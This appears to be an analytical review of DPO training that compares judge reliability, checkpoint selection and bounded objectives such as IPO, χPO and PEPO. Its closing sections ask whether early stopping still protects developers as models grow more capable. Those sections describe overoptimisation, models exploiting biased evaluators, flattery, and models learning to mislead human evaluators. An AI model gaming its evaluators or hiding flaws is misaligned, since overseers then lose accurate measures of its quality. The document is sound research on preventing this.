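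One judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored all four chat benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mahadik and colleagues therefore had a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, score the same responses. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' overall rankings of the nine shared settings correlated at 0.90 or higher. The judges disagreed on the ranking for the smallest model, possibly because its responses under different settings were too similar to tell apart. Correlations on single benchmarks were sometimes much lower, falling to 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14 billion parameters.

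High agreement between the two judges makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks explain the rankings, but as Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out biases that both share.

A single benchmark can also be an outlier. In an additional experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with each of the other three chat benchmarks, which agreed closely with one another (correlations between 0.87 and 0.95). It was the only one in which the judge gave its verdict as a single token. Mahadik and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it. Barla and colleagues measured their language models' win rates only on AlpacaEval 2, although with a different judge.

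### Copied settings and partial runs

Tuning every model separately takes a lot of compute, so developers often copy settings from a smaller model or a published recipe. This was risky in the Qwen3 experiments. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared settings correlated fairly well between the two smallest models (0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between a small and a large model was negative (−0.72 to −0.13).

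When Mahadik and colleagues combined all eleven benchmarks, the same setting was best for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. At 4B it was almost the worst of the nine, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8B its regret was only 0.29. Chance may partly explain this irregular pattern, because the team trained each setting only once.

The best setting also varied with the preference pairs. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and measured the regret of using the setting that was best for the Olmo pairs. The regret was zero at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1.00 at 8B and 14B, where the best setting for the Olmo pairs was the worst for UltraFeedback.

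The training budget may explain part of this, because an epoch has 469 steps on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on the Olmo pairs. For the two largest models, the best peak learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback and 10⁻⁶ on the Olmo pairs, so the budget, measured as steps times peak rate, was almost the same (0.0019 and 0.0020). Using the Olmo rate on UltraFeedback would have cut the budget there to about a quarter. The match could be a coincidence, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ was the highest rate tested on UltraFeedback and the best β also differed.

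Short runs of the target model were a better guide than copied settings. After 600 steps, or about 30% of an epoch, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one, most closely in the smaller models. At 4B, the setting that ranked first after 600 steps also ranked first at the end. A developer can therefore start many runs, score them early and finish only the promising ones.

Early rankings can still fluctuate. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation between the intermediate and final chat rankings was only 0.08 at step 96, but 0.72 at step 144. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using early scores to narrow the set of candidates, but they don't set a universal stopping point. The rankings also don't show when a run should end, since they only compare runs at the same point in training.

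### Whether early stopping is an option

Barla and colleagues conclude from their curves that "early-stopping is not an option". They argue that developers can't monitor response quality during training and that validation loss is a poor substitute. This motivates PEPO, their ensemble method.

Their experiments contradict the first half of the argument. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch, generated answers to AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare those answers with the starting model's. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging the answers took about 30 minutes on a fast GPU, while an epoch of ordinary training took 3.6 hours. If both ran on the same hardware, scoring each epoch would add about 14% to the training time. The paper also compares methods at their best epochs, which is early stopping based on a judge's score.

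Mahadik and colleagues scored checkpoints more often, every 200 steps on the Olmo pairs. Evaluation, which included eleven benchmarks and two judges, used 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours they report, or 29%. Monitoring response quality is therefore feasible, at least at these model sizes. Barla and colleagues' evidence rules out stopping on validation loss alone. Their stronger claim would need evidence that judges' scores are just as unreliable. Their curves can't provide it because the judge's win rate is their measure of quality.

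### The probability of chosen responses

Larger margins are a poor signal for selecting checkpoints, as Curci and colleagues' results with pairs from two fixed models suggested. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) proposes tracking the probability of the chosen responses instead.

The experiment concerns a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses software tools in simulated customer-service conversations. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the model's own attempts at the tasks. Each pair contrasts an action from a successful attempt with an action from a failed attempt at the same task. Tang then ran DPO with 16 combinations of settings and tested the results on 375 tasks. The paper describes three of them in detail:

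| Result | β | Peak rate | Steps | Change in log-probability of chosen actions | Margin | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Near-total failure on banking tasks | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

The two damaged models had larger margins than the best one, and accuracy was nearly the same for all three. Only the probability of the chosen actions correctly separated the best model from the damaged ones, and Tang found it the most useful signal across all 16 settings. The recommendation is to prefer models that keep chosen actions at least as probable as they are in the reference model.

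Rafailov and colleagues' summarization results seem to conflict with this, since win rates improved while the chosen responses became somewhat less probable. The kind of task may explain the difference. Many summaries of a post are equally good, so a model can write better ones while the exact text in the dataset becomes less likely. At a given point in a customer-service task, perhaps only one or two tool calls are correct, so the model will usually make more mistakes if those calls become less probable.

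The source of the chosen responses may also matter. The Reddit summaries resembled the reference model's own output, so some fall in their probability was to be expected. Tang used only successful attempts as chosen responses, so training could raise the probability of those actions by lowering that of failed ones.

The evidence for Tang's rule is still limited. Multiplying steps by peak learning rate gives 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.0012 for the three models, so any signal that tracks the amount of training would have ranked them correctly. The runs were also long for such a small dataset, since even 100 steps with batches of 8 amount to about five passes over the pairs. A fall in the chosen actions' probability is a reasonable warning sign for tool calls, but a developer who applied the same rule to summaries would probably stop training too soon.

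### Errors that model judges make

Random errors by a judge are fairly harmless to selection. If the judge picks the wrong response with probability e, regardless of what the responses contain, a true win rate w appears on average as

½ + (1 − 2e) · (w − ½)

If each comparison has a probability e = 0.35 of giving the wrong result, a true win rate of 70% appears as 56%. The better checkpoint still tends to score higher. The developer can compensate by using more prompts, but needs about eleven times as many to measure the same difference with the same precision.

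A 35% error rate is realistic for a model judge. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka tested their main judge, GLM-5.1, on 80 pairs with known preferences. It agreed with the known preference on 14 of 20 mathematics pairs, 12 of 20 pairs about factual honesty and 26 of 40 technical questions. Only the combined result, 52 of 80 (65%), is convincing evidence that the judge does better than chance. They call all three separate results clearly above chance, but random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time.

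Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can change the ranking of the checkpoints. Mahadik and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor responses in a certain position, longer responses and text they generated themselves. *Towards Spec Learning* adds that a confident tone can sway a judge and that adding certain phrases to a response can inflate its score.

Position bias is the easiest to reduce. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka collected three verdicts on each pair, varied the order of the responses and took the majority. They also picked a judge from a different model family than the models they compared, to limit bias towards a familiar style. In the Qwen3 experiments, the Elo and Arena-Hard judgements covered both orders, but the MT-Bench judgements always had the trained model's response first. A fixed order should affect every setting's score similarly, so it probably distorts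 the ranking less than the scores.

A judge's bias towards longer responses is harder to deal with because DPO often makes responses longer. The effect of this bias then grows during the run and may favour later checkpoints. AlpacaEval 2 offers a win rate adjusted for length, but this adjustment doesn't remove other biases.

Human judges can catch some errors that model judges share, but scoring 20 checkpoints on 805 prompts each would take 16,100 comparisons, or about 537 hours at two minutes per comparison. Mahadik and colleagues suggest a less time-consuming approach, in which people check selected cases before an important deployment if two model judges rank the settings differently. This would miss biases that both model judges share. People also tend to favour longer answers, and more capable models may become better at misleading them.

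### Selection is also optimisation

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest score optimises that score, even though it changes no parameters. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each truly wins half of its comparisons with a fixed alternative. On 805 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) ≈ 1.76 percentage points

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to be about 3.3 points better than it is. This inflation grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts:

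| Equally good checkpoints | Inflation with 256 prompts | With 805 prompts | With 3,220 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 points | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 5.8 points | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Real checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts and resemble each other, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, it falls from 3.3 points to about 1.6.

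The remedy is to score the selected checkpoint again on fresh prompts. Its luck on the first set does not carry over, so the second score is a fair estimate of the average score the same judge would give it. Reporting only the first score overstates the benefit of training.

The best of Tang's 16 settings raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355, but Tang measured that gain on the same 375 tasks used to choose the setting. With three runs per task, the average has a standard error of about 0.014 if each run either succeeds or fails and all outcomes are independent. The best of 16 equally good models would then appear about 0.025 better than it is, which is more than the reported gain. The real inflation is smaller because all the settings were tested on the same tasks, but measuring how much of the improvement is genuine would require new tasks.

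A training run may also turn out well because of the random order of its data. The resulting checkpoint's advantage is real and will hold on fresh prompts, but it may disappear in another run with the same learning rate and β. Each result in the Qwen3 grid comes from a single training run, which limits what the grid can show about the best settings.

Testing checkpoints on new prompts doesn't remove the judge's bias. Suppose the judge's scores have no random error but are the sum of quality and a bias that is unrelated to quality and varies just as much among checkpoints. If both are normally distributed, half of the winning checkpoint's apparent advantage is bias, by the same formula that Gao and colleagues applied to reward models. The full advantage will still appear on any number of new prompts because the judge makes the same error each time.

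The outcome is worse if the bias grows as quality falls. Suppose an early checkpoint truly beats the starting model 60% of the time and a later one 57%, but the later one writes longer answers, which raise its judged win rate by five points. The judged win rates then average 60% and 62%. With 805 independent prompts for each checkpoint, the worse one gets the higher score about four times in five. With a hundred times as many prompts, it gets the higher score almost every time.

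## Training objectives that bound the model without a stopping rule

If a biased score can lead developers to pick the worse checkpoint, they might prefer an objective that makes the choice matter less. A bounded objective has a finite optimum, or a penalty that still restrains the model when training has converged. DPO has neither property on separable pairs. Some proposed replacements limit the margin, others limit how much more probable a response can become, and one only adjusts β. Most add settings to tune.

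### A finite target for the margin

IPO, the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, has the squared loss (m − 1)², so a pair that overshoots a margin of 1 pulls the model back. The target corresponds to a log-ratio shift of 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. (The original paper writes this shift as 1/(2τ), so its τ is half the β used here.)

If judges prefer one response with probability η, the average loss is

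η · (m − 1)² + (1 − η) · (m + 1)²

which is lowest at m = 2η − 1. Moving from a 90% preference to certainty raises the best margin from 0.8 to 1, whereas under the logistic loss it rises from 2.2 to infinity. An IPO run can also finish. Under gradient flow on a single pair, m = 1 − e^(−2t), which comes within 1% of the target at t = 2.3.

Label smoothing is another name for conservative DPO's assumption that each label has a fixed probability q of being wrong. The loss becomes

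loss = −(1 − q) · log σ(m) − q · log σ(−m)

The slope of the loss is zero where σ(m) = 1 − q, so the best margin for a unanimous label is log [(1 − q)/q]. This is about 4.6 for 1% smoothing, 2.2 for 10% and 1.4 for 20%. If the margin exceeds this target, the loss pushes it back only weakly because the slope never exceeds q, whereas the slope of IPO's loss grows with the overshoot.

In principle, further epochs change nothing once every pair has reached its target. But the margin is still purely relative, so in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, neither IPO nor label smoothing can distinguish the model that favoured A from the one that moved nearly all its probability to C. This may be why IPO still overoptimised in the Reddit experiment, though less than DPO.

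A finite target doesn't guarantee better scores. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison of models trained on UltraFeedback. IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.6% with Llama-3-8B and 20.3% with Mistral-7B, compared with 40.3% and 26.8% for DPO. On MT-Bench, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO with both models.

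### Coverage of one model or of every model

An objective must account for how well the data cover unseen responses to keep probability from moving to them. The coverage measure C in Barla and colleagues' analysis is a concentrability coefficient.

DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce. This condition is called all-policy concentrability, since reinforcement learning researchers call a model a policy. It requires the data to include evidence against every bad behavior the model might learn. Under single-policy concentrability, the data need to cover only the model one hopes to match, so covering one good way of answering is enough.

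Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show the difference with an example that has one prompt, four possible responses and 1,000 preference pairs. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe response worth ½. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. The rest of the time it gives the fourth response, which is also worth 0. A model that always gives the safe response has C = 2, and one that always gives one of the rare responses has C = 2,000.

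Suppose that training can express only two scoring functions, which disagree about which rare response is the good one. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so both functions fit it equally well. If training settles on the wrong function, the penalty determines how much damage follows. With β = 0.05, the best models under that function are:

| Penalty | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Average true reward |
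|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL, as in DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χ² and KL | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The KL penalty lets the model put almost all its probability on a response that the data give no information about, and the result is far worse than the reference model. With the χ² penalty, the model still has the wrong scoring function, but it mostly gives the response that the data support.

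### Limiting how far a response can rise

The last row of the table is the optimum of χ²-regularised preference optimization (χPO), which Huang and colleagues obtain by changing one line of DPO. Let z be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO's margin uses log z for each response, and χPO uses z + log z:

m = β · { [z_c + log z_c] − [z_r + log z_r] }

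The extra term corresponds to a penalty on the average of z over the trained model's responses. If the dataset's responses came from the reference model, that average equals C, so the objective directly penalizes the model for relying on poorly covered responses.

If the true scores span a range R, the best model under this penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million. The limit applies only to increases, and a response can still become as improbable as under DPO.

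χPO's loss is also no longer purely relative. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, DPO gives both trained models a loss of 0.489. χPO gives 0.417 to the model that favours A and 0.485 to the one that moved to C, so the better model has the lower loss.

The logistic loss would still reward ever larger margins, so the algorithm clips them at 2R. Nobody knows R for real preferences, so a developer has to guess it.

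The guarantee leaves β open as well. Without constants and logarithms, the trained model falls short of any comparison model with coverage C by at most

√(C/n) + β · C + 1/(β · n)

where n is the number of pairs. A high β keeps the model too close to the reference, while a low one allows overoptimisation. The best value is about 1/√(C · n), which depends on the coverage of a good model that nobody has yet found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Their theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee for preferences in general.

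Their experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and the Reddit summarisation data. GPT-4o compared the final models' summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives average win rates and standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
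| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO's clearest advantage is at β = 0.005, where DPO collapses and χPO barely changes over four epochs. But its best result is no better than DPO's after one epoch at β = 0.05, allowing for the errors. For a developer who already stops DPO at the right time, the gain is protection against a bad setting and not a better model.

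At β = 0.05, χPO also lost about 8 points between two and four epochs, so it still needed a limit on training there. Those two runs aren't directly comparable, because they also differed in two other settings. To make training more stable, Huang and colleagues replaced z + log z with z^α + γ · log z and ran a small grid search, described in the paper's appendix, over α (¼ and 1) and γ (0.1 and 1). The settings they list imply that only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used α = 1, the full χ² penalty. The four-epoch run used a smaller α and a smaller γ. DPO had no corresponding search, and the appendix doesn't include the score used to choose the settings.

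### An added supervised loss

Another approach, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds ordinary supervised training to DPO:

loss = −log σ(m) − α · β · log π(y|x)

where y is a response that the model should continue to find probable, and α here is the weight of the added term. If y comes from the reference model, the average of this term equals α · β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. It therefore acts as a second KL penalty, in the opposite direction from the usual one. In the three-response example, this divergence is 0.97 nats for the model that favours A and 2.41 for the one that moved to C.

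The choice of supervised text determines whether the margin has a limit. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses to a prompt, and the preference label is unanimous. If the supervised text contains both responses equally often, making the rejected one less probable increases the supervised loss. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the margin stops at log 9, the same as with 10% smoothing. If the text contains only the chosen response, the supervised loss doesn't penalize making the rejected one less probable, and the margin can grow without limit.

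Barla and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues suggested using the chosen responses. That version keeps the probability of the chosen responses from falling, as it often does in plain DPO, but doesn't give the loss a finite optimum.

The single-policy guarantee for this method requires the set of possible scoring functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this condition. Huang and colleagues show, in a slightly larger version of the four-response example, that the method can fail no matter how heavily the developer weights the supervised loss.

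### Adjusting β for each pair

ε-DPO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, keeps the logistic loss and changes β during training. For each pair it estimates what the model would look like with a slightly lower or higher β, by extrapolating between the trained model's and the reference model's scores for each token. If the chosen response's advantage over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If the advantage grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

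The method needs no additional passes through either model. It had higher scores than DPO on most of the benchmarks:

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ε-DPO | 35.6% | 17.2% | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% | 8.0 |

Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose setup they followed, so some of the difference may come from details that varied between the two sets of runs.

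These gains don't come from a bound. The best margin for a unanimous label is still infinite at every positive β, and the published algorithm runs "while not converged", though the logistic loss never converges on separable pairs. When Lee and colleagues compared several values of ε, larger values made the KL divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rise faster. So ε is another setting that affects how far a run of fixed length moves the model, and a developer still needs a stopping point.

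### Pessimism from an ensemble

χPO treats a response as uncertain if the reference model rarely gives it. That is a poor guide when the preference data come from other models, as in UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation with three responses. The data contained mostly the best response, but the reference model almost never gave it. χPO treated the best response as too uncertain and chose an inferior one. Their ensemble method, PEPO, found the best response once it had enough data.

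Each member of the ensemble is a small LoRA adapter trained on its own share of the preference pairs. To write a response, PEPO takes the lowest probability any adapter gives to each possible next token and rescales these minimums to add up to one. If one adapter gives a token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02, PEPO uses 0.02 before rescaling.

In theory, each adapter also has a finite target. PEPO adds a positive number to the margin inside the loss, chosen so that a response that won w of n comparisons has a predicted probability of w/(n + 2). One win in one comparison gives 33%, and ten wins in ten give 83%. The language-model experiments instead add a constant 0.1. Each adapter's loss is then log(1 + e^(−m − 0.1)), which keeps falling as the margin m grows, so only the combination of adapters restrains the model.

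PEPO's single-policy guarantee for finite sets of prompts and responses doesn't require the developer to know where the responses came from. However, the number of adapters must be at least

3.5 · log(prompts × responses² / δ)

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For one prompt, 20 possible responses and δ = 5%, that means 32 adapters. Barla and colleagues got their best results in a simulation of this size with three. For responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula requires more than 80,000 adapters, while the language-model experiments used between two and four. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't cover its use on language models.

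The experiments nevertheless favour PEPO. The table shows win rates against each starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judge:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

PEPO leads χPO by about two and a half standard errors in each case. But Barla and colleagues report each method at its best epoch, so they used the judge's score to choose checkpoints even for methods meant to make that unnecessary. They also compared several ensemble sizes for PEPO but describe only one configuration for each of the other two methods. All the results come from a single random seed.

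The exact version of PEPO samples whole responses from one adapter and rejects those to which the other adapters assign low probability. Its acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, so longer training also makes this version less practical. Evaluating a model this way took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token approximation.

### Labels that are wrong in one direction

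These methods all treat the labels as evidence of quality, so they handle consistent bias less well than sampling error. For example, suppose a prompt has one correct answer and one persuasive wrong answer, and every label favours the wrong one. For χPO, the calculation assumes R = 1, which clips the margin at 2. The supervised loss uses the reference model's own responses and α = 0.2. With β = 0.1, training each objective to its optimum gives the following probabilities of the wrong answer.

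| Objective | Final margin | Wrong answer, if it started at 50% | Wrong answer, if it started at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| DPO with 10% smoothing | 2.2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 2.2 or 1.4 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| IPO | 1 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| χPO | 2 | over 99.99% | 1.8% |

None of the objectives corrects the error, and at this β most of the finite margins barely limit its effect. A stricter β limits it more. At β = 1, a wrong answer that started at 50% would end at 73% under IPO and 90% under label smoothing. But correct labels would move the model just as little, so the developer has to decide how far to trust the labels before knowing which ones are wrong.

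χPO does much better if the reference model rarely gives the wrong answer. This protection has a cost too, since a correct answer that started at 0.1% would also reach only 1.8%. If the reference model already gives the wrong answer half the time, χPO offers almost no protection.

ε-DPO could make such an error worse. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs whose β it lowers have larger margins on average than those whose β it raises. If the model learns a bias easily, the biased pairs will tend to have large margins, and a lower β then permits a larger shift for the same margin.

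The theorems for χPO and PEPO don't help with a bias that all the judges share because, like Wills and colleagues' bound, they don't treat it as an error. PEPO's adapters would also agree about it, because a random split puts it into every subset. Splitting the pairs by judge could expose a bias only if some judges don't have it.

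## Whether the bound holds as models become more capable

When the labels favour a persuasive wrong answer, all of these objectives train the model towards it as if it were a good one. Developers therefore still depend on ending training early and on evaluators who notice when a model has got worse. Some failures are easy to notice, like the string of numbers that Zhang and colleagues' model produced at a low β. The safety question is whether the same practice protects developers when evaluators can't see the model's mistakes.

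AI safety researchers call one version of this problem edge instantiation. The solution that scores highest on a stated objective is often an extreme one that nobody had in mind when writing the objective. For example, judges may prefer answers with a few headings because headings help readers, but a model that maximizes this preference may write answers made up almost entirely of headings. Early stopping prevents this only if training ends before the model reaches that extreme.

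### What a KL budget rules out

A limit on KL divergence also limits how common any single behaviour can become. Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its responses to a prompt, and the trained model shows it in a fraction q. Whatever else has changed, the KL divergence between them is at least

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Solving for q gives the highest frequency that a budget permits:

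| Frequency in the reference model | Highest frequency within 1 nat | Highest frequency within 5 nats | Nats needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 100% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 80% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 41% | 13.8 |

A tight budget gives some protection against behaviour that the reference model almost never shows, but little against exaggerated versions of ordinary habits, such as overconfidence or flattery, which may already appear in one response in ten.

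Real runs can also go far beyond these budgets. Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.01 ended 0.54 nats per token from its reference model, or 54 nats over a response of 100 tokens. Most of that divergence probably came from harmless changes of wording. The bound shows only that the KL divergence alone would not have ruled out an extreme behaviour.

Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied alongside reinforcement learning, also shows how much a few nats allow. In this method, a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This moves the distribution of responses by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so picking the best of 60,000 moves it only about 10 nats. If the reward model has a flaw, a search through 60,000 responses has a good chance of finding it. Gao and colleagues also warn that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour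 while keeping the KL divergence small.

### The case for a safeguard that scales

The optimistic argument is that early stopping and small epoch counts should work at least as well on stronger models. It assumes that damage grows with distance from the reference model, that training budgets limit that distance, that larger models lose less quality at a given distance, and that evaluators improve along with the models they judge.

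The curves of quality against KL divergence rise and then fall, which supports the link between distance and damage, at least for large distances. But two models equally far from the reference may differ greatly in quality, because KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of the change. A small shift towards flattery can do more harm than a large shift in vocabulary.

Training budgets limit distance less directly than the argument suggests, because they restrict how far the parameters can move, and the same movement may change one model's behaviour more than another's. A more capable model may learn more from each preference pair, so the same number of epochs would then permit a larger change. In the growth equation for a single pair, this means a larger constant c, which has the same effect as a larger training budget.

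The evidence that larger models need smaller budgets is mixed. Mahadik and colleagues estimated the best learning rate for chat quality at each size of Qwen3 model they tested, and found that it rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell through 14 billion. The fall would be expected if larger models changed more per step, though they present the trend only as a description of those five models. In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, the smallest model moved furthest from its reference under the same settings. A budget set for an older model could therefore be too loose or too strict for a new one, and a developer has to measure the KL divergence to find out.

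Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models were less prone to overoptimisation under DPO and related losses. Gao and colleagues found little difference in overoptimisation when they used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The true scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the reward model's errors faster. The gap between the proxy score and the true score was also nearly the same. The larger model gained less from training. Results were similar with a much larger reward model.

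These studies are encouraging, but neither could detect a model that had learned to mislead its evaluator. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model could not be misled, because its scores were correct by definition. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 Turbo judged summaries written by far weaker models. The worry about capable models is the opposite case, where the model knows or can do more than its evaluator.

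Evaluators also improve, because developers can use stronger models as judges, give human testers better tools and add tests for problems they missed before. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, for example when a program can be run against a thorough set of tests. But evaluators have to keep up with the models, and a stronger judge may share blind spots with the model it evaluates.

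DPO also gives a model less opportunity to exploit an evaluator than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model gets a high score, and the next update makes similar responses more likely. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so an evaluator used only to choose among 20 checkpoints affects the result through that one choice, which carries at most log 20 ≈ 3 nats of information. This protection is incomplete because the same kind of evaluator may have labelled the preference pairs, in which case its biases can enter through thousands of labels.

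### The case for fragility

The pessimistic argument is that developers chose training budgets by keeping the settings that scored highest, but scores track quality only where evaluators can see flaws. More capable models can produce flaws that are harder to see. If this argument is right, the past success of short training is mainly evidence that it prevents visible damage.

Developers chose many published training budgets by evaluators' scores, as the Olmo 3 recipe shows. Some of those scores come from mathematics problems with known answers, where a persuasive explanation can't make a wrong answer count as right. Such tests constrain the choice of settings even if the judges of chat responses are easy to impress. They help less with open-ended advice, which has no answer key.

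Almost by definition, a score can't reflect flaws the evaluator doesn't see, but those flaws may appear together with visible ones. If overtraining makes a model repetitive before it makes the model deceptive, an evaluator who stops the run because of the repetition also prevents the deception. This protection depends on the order in which the flaws appear, as it did with length and quality. A more capable model might avoid repetition for longer, which would deprive the evaluator of that warning.

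A model that can produce a hidden flaw will learn to do so only if something in training favours the flaw. With DPO on fixed pairs, either the labels must favour persuasive errors or probability must shift towards them by chance. Under reinforcement learning, the score only has to be higher when the model happens to make such an error.

### How a biased evaluator changes the stopping point

A simple calculation shows how much an evaluator's bias can matter. Let t be the amount of training, on a scale where true quality peaks at t = 1, and let the true gain over the reference model be

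t − t²/2

The evaluator sees this gain but also gives credit of b · t for flaws that look impressive, such as invented evidence or unjustified confidence. The score is then t − t²/2 + b · t, which is highest at t = 1 + b. At that point the true gain is

(1 + b) − (1 + b)²/2 = (1 − b²)/2

| Bias b | Stopping point with the best score | Evaluator's score there | True gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
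| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.13 | −0.63 |

A small bias does little harm, because quality is nearly flat around its peak. At b = 0.2, selection loses only 4% of the possible gain. At b = 1, the chosen checkpoint is no better than the model that training started from, and at b = 1.5 it is worse. The evaluator's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who saw only that score would think the last model was the best.

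A cap fixed in advance at t = T gives a true gain of (1 − (T − 1)²)/2, whatever the evaluator's bias. The cap does better than selection when T is closer to 1 than b is to 0. For example, a cap at 0.5 or 1.5 gives a gain of 0.375, the same as an evaluator with b = 0.5. A rough cap is better than a badly biased evaluator but worse than a slightly biased one. A developer can also combine the two methods. With a cap at 1.5 and an evaluator whose bias is 1, the run stops at 1.5 and keeps a gain of 0.375 that selection alone would have lost.

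Developers usually take the cap from earlier tuning. Suppose a developer set it to T = 1.2 on an older model, when the bias was 0.2. If the bias grows to 1 with a new model, keeping the old cap still gives a gain of 0.48, while choosing a new stopping point by the evaluator's score gives no gain. This favours keeping existing settings.

But a new model may also change faster. If it moves 1.5 times as far per step, the old number of steps takes it to t = 1.8, where the gain is 0.18. If it moves twice as far, it reaches t = 2.4 and ends up worse than it started, with a gain of −0.48. The developer therefore needs to adjust the number of steps, but using the evaluator to do so reintroduces the bias. The developer could instead adjust the steps until the new model reaches the same KL divergence as the old one, which requires no judgement of quality. This works only if quality peaks at a similar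 distance in both models. Gao and colleagues' result for two model sizes suggests that it might, though they studied reinforcement learning and used an evaluator that no model could mislead.

More capable models may also benefit more from training. If the true gain is a · t − t²/2, the best possible gain is a²/2, and an evaluator with bias b loses a share (b/a)² of it. If a and b both double, the share lost stays the same. Optimists expect b/a to stay constant or shrink as models improve, while pessimists expect it to grow.

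### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to people. They used reinforcement learning, not DPO. In a reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. In a programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to difficult problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were right.

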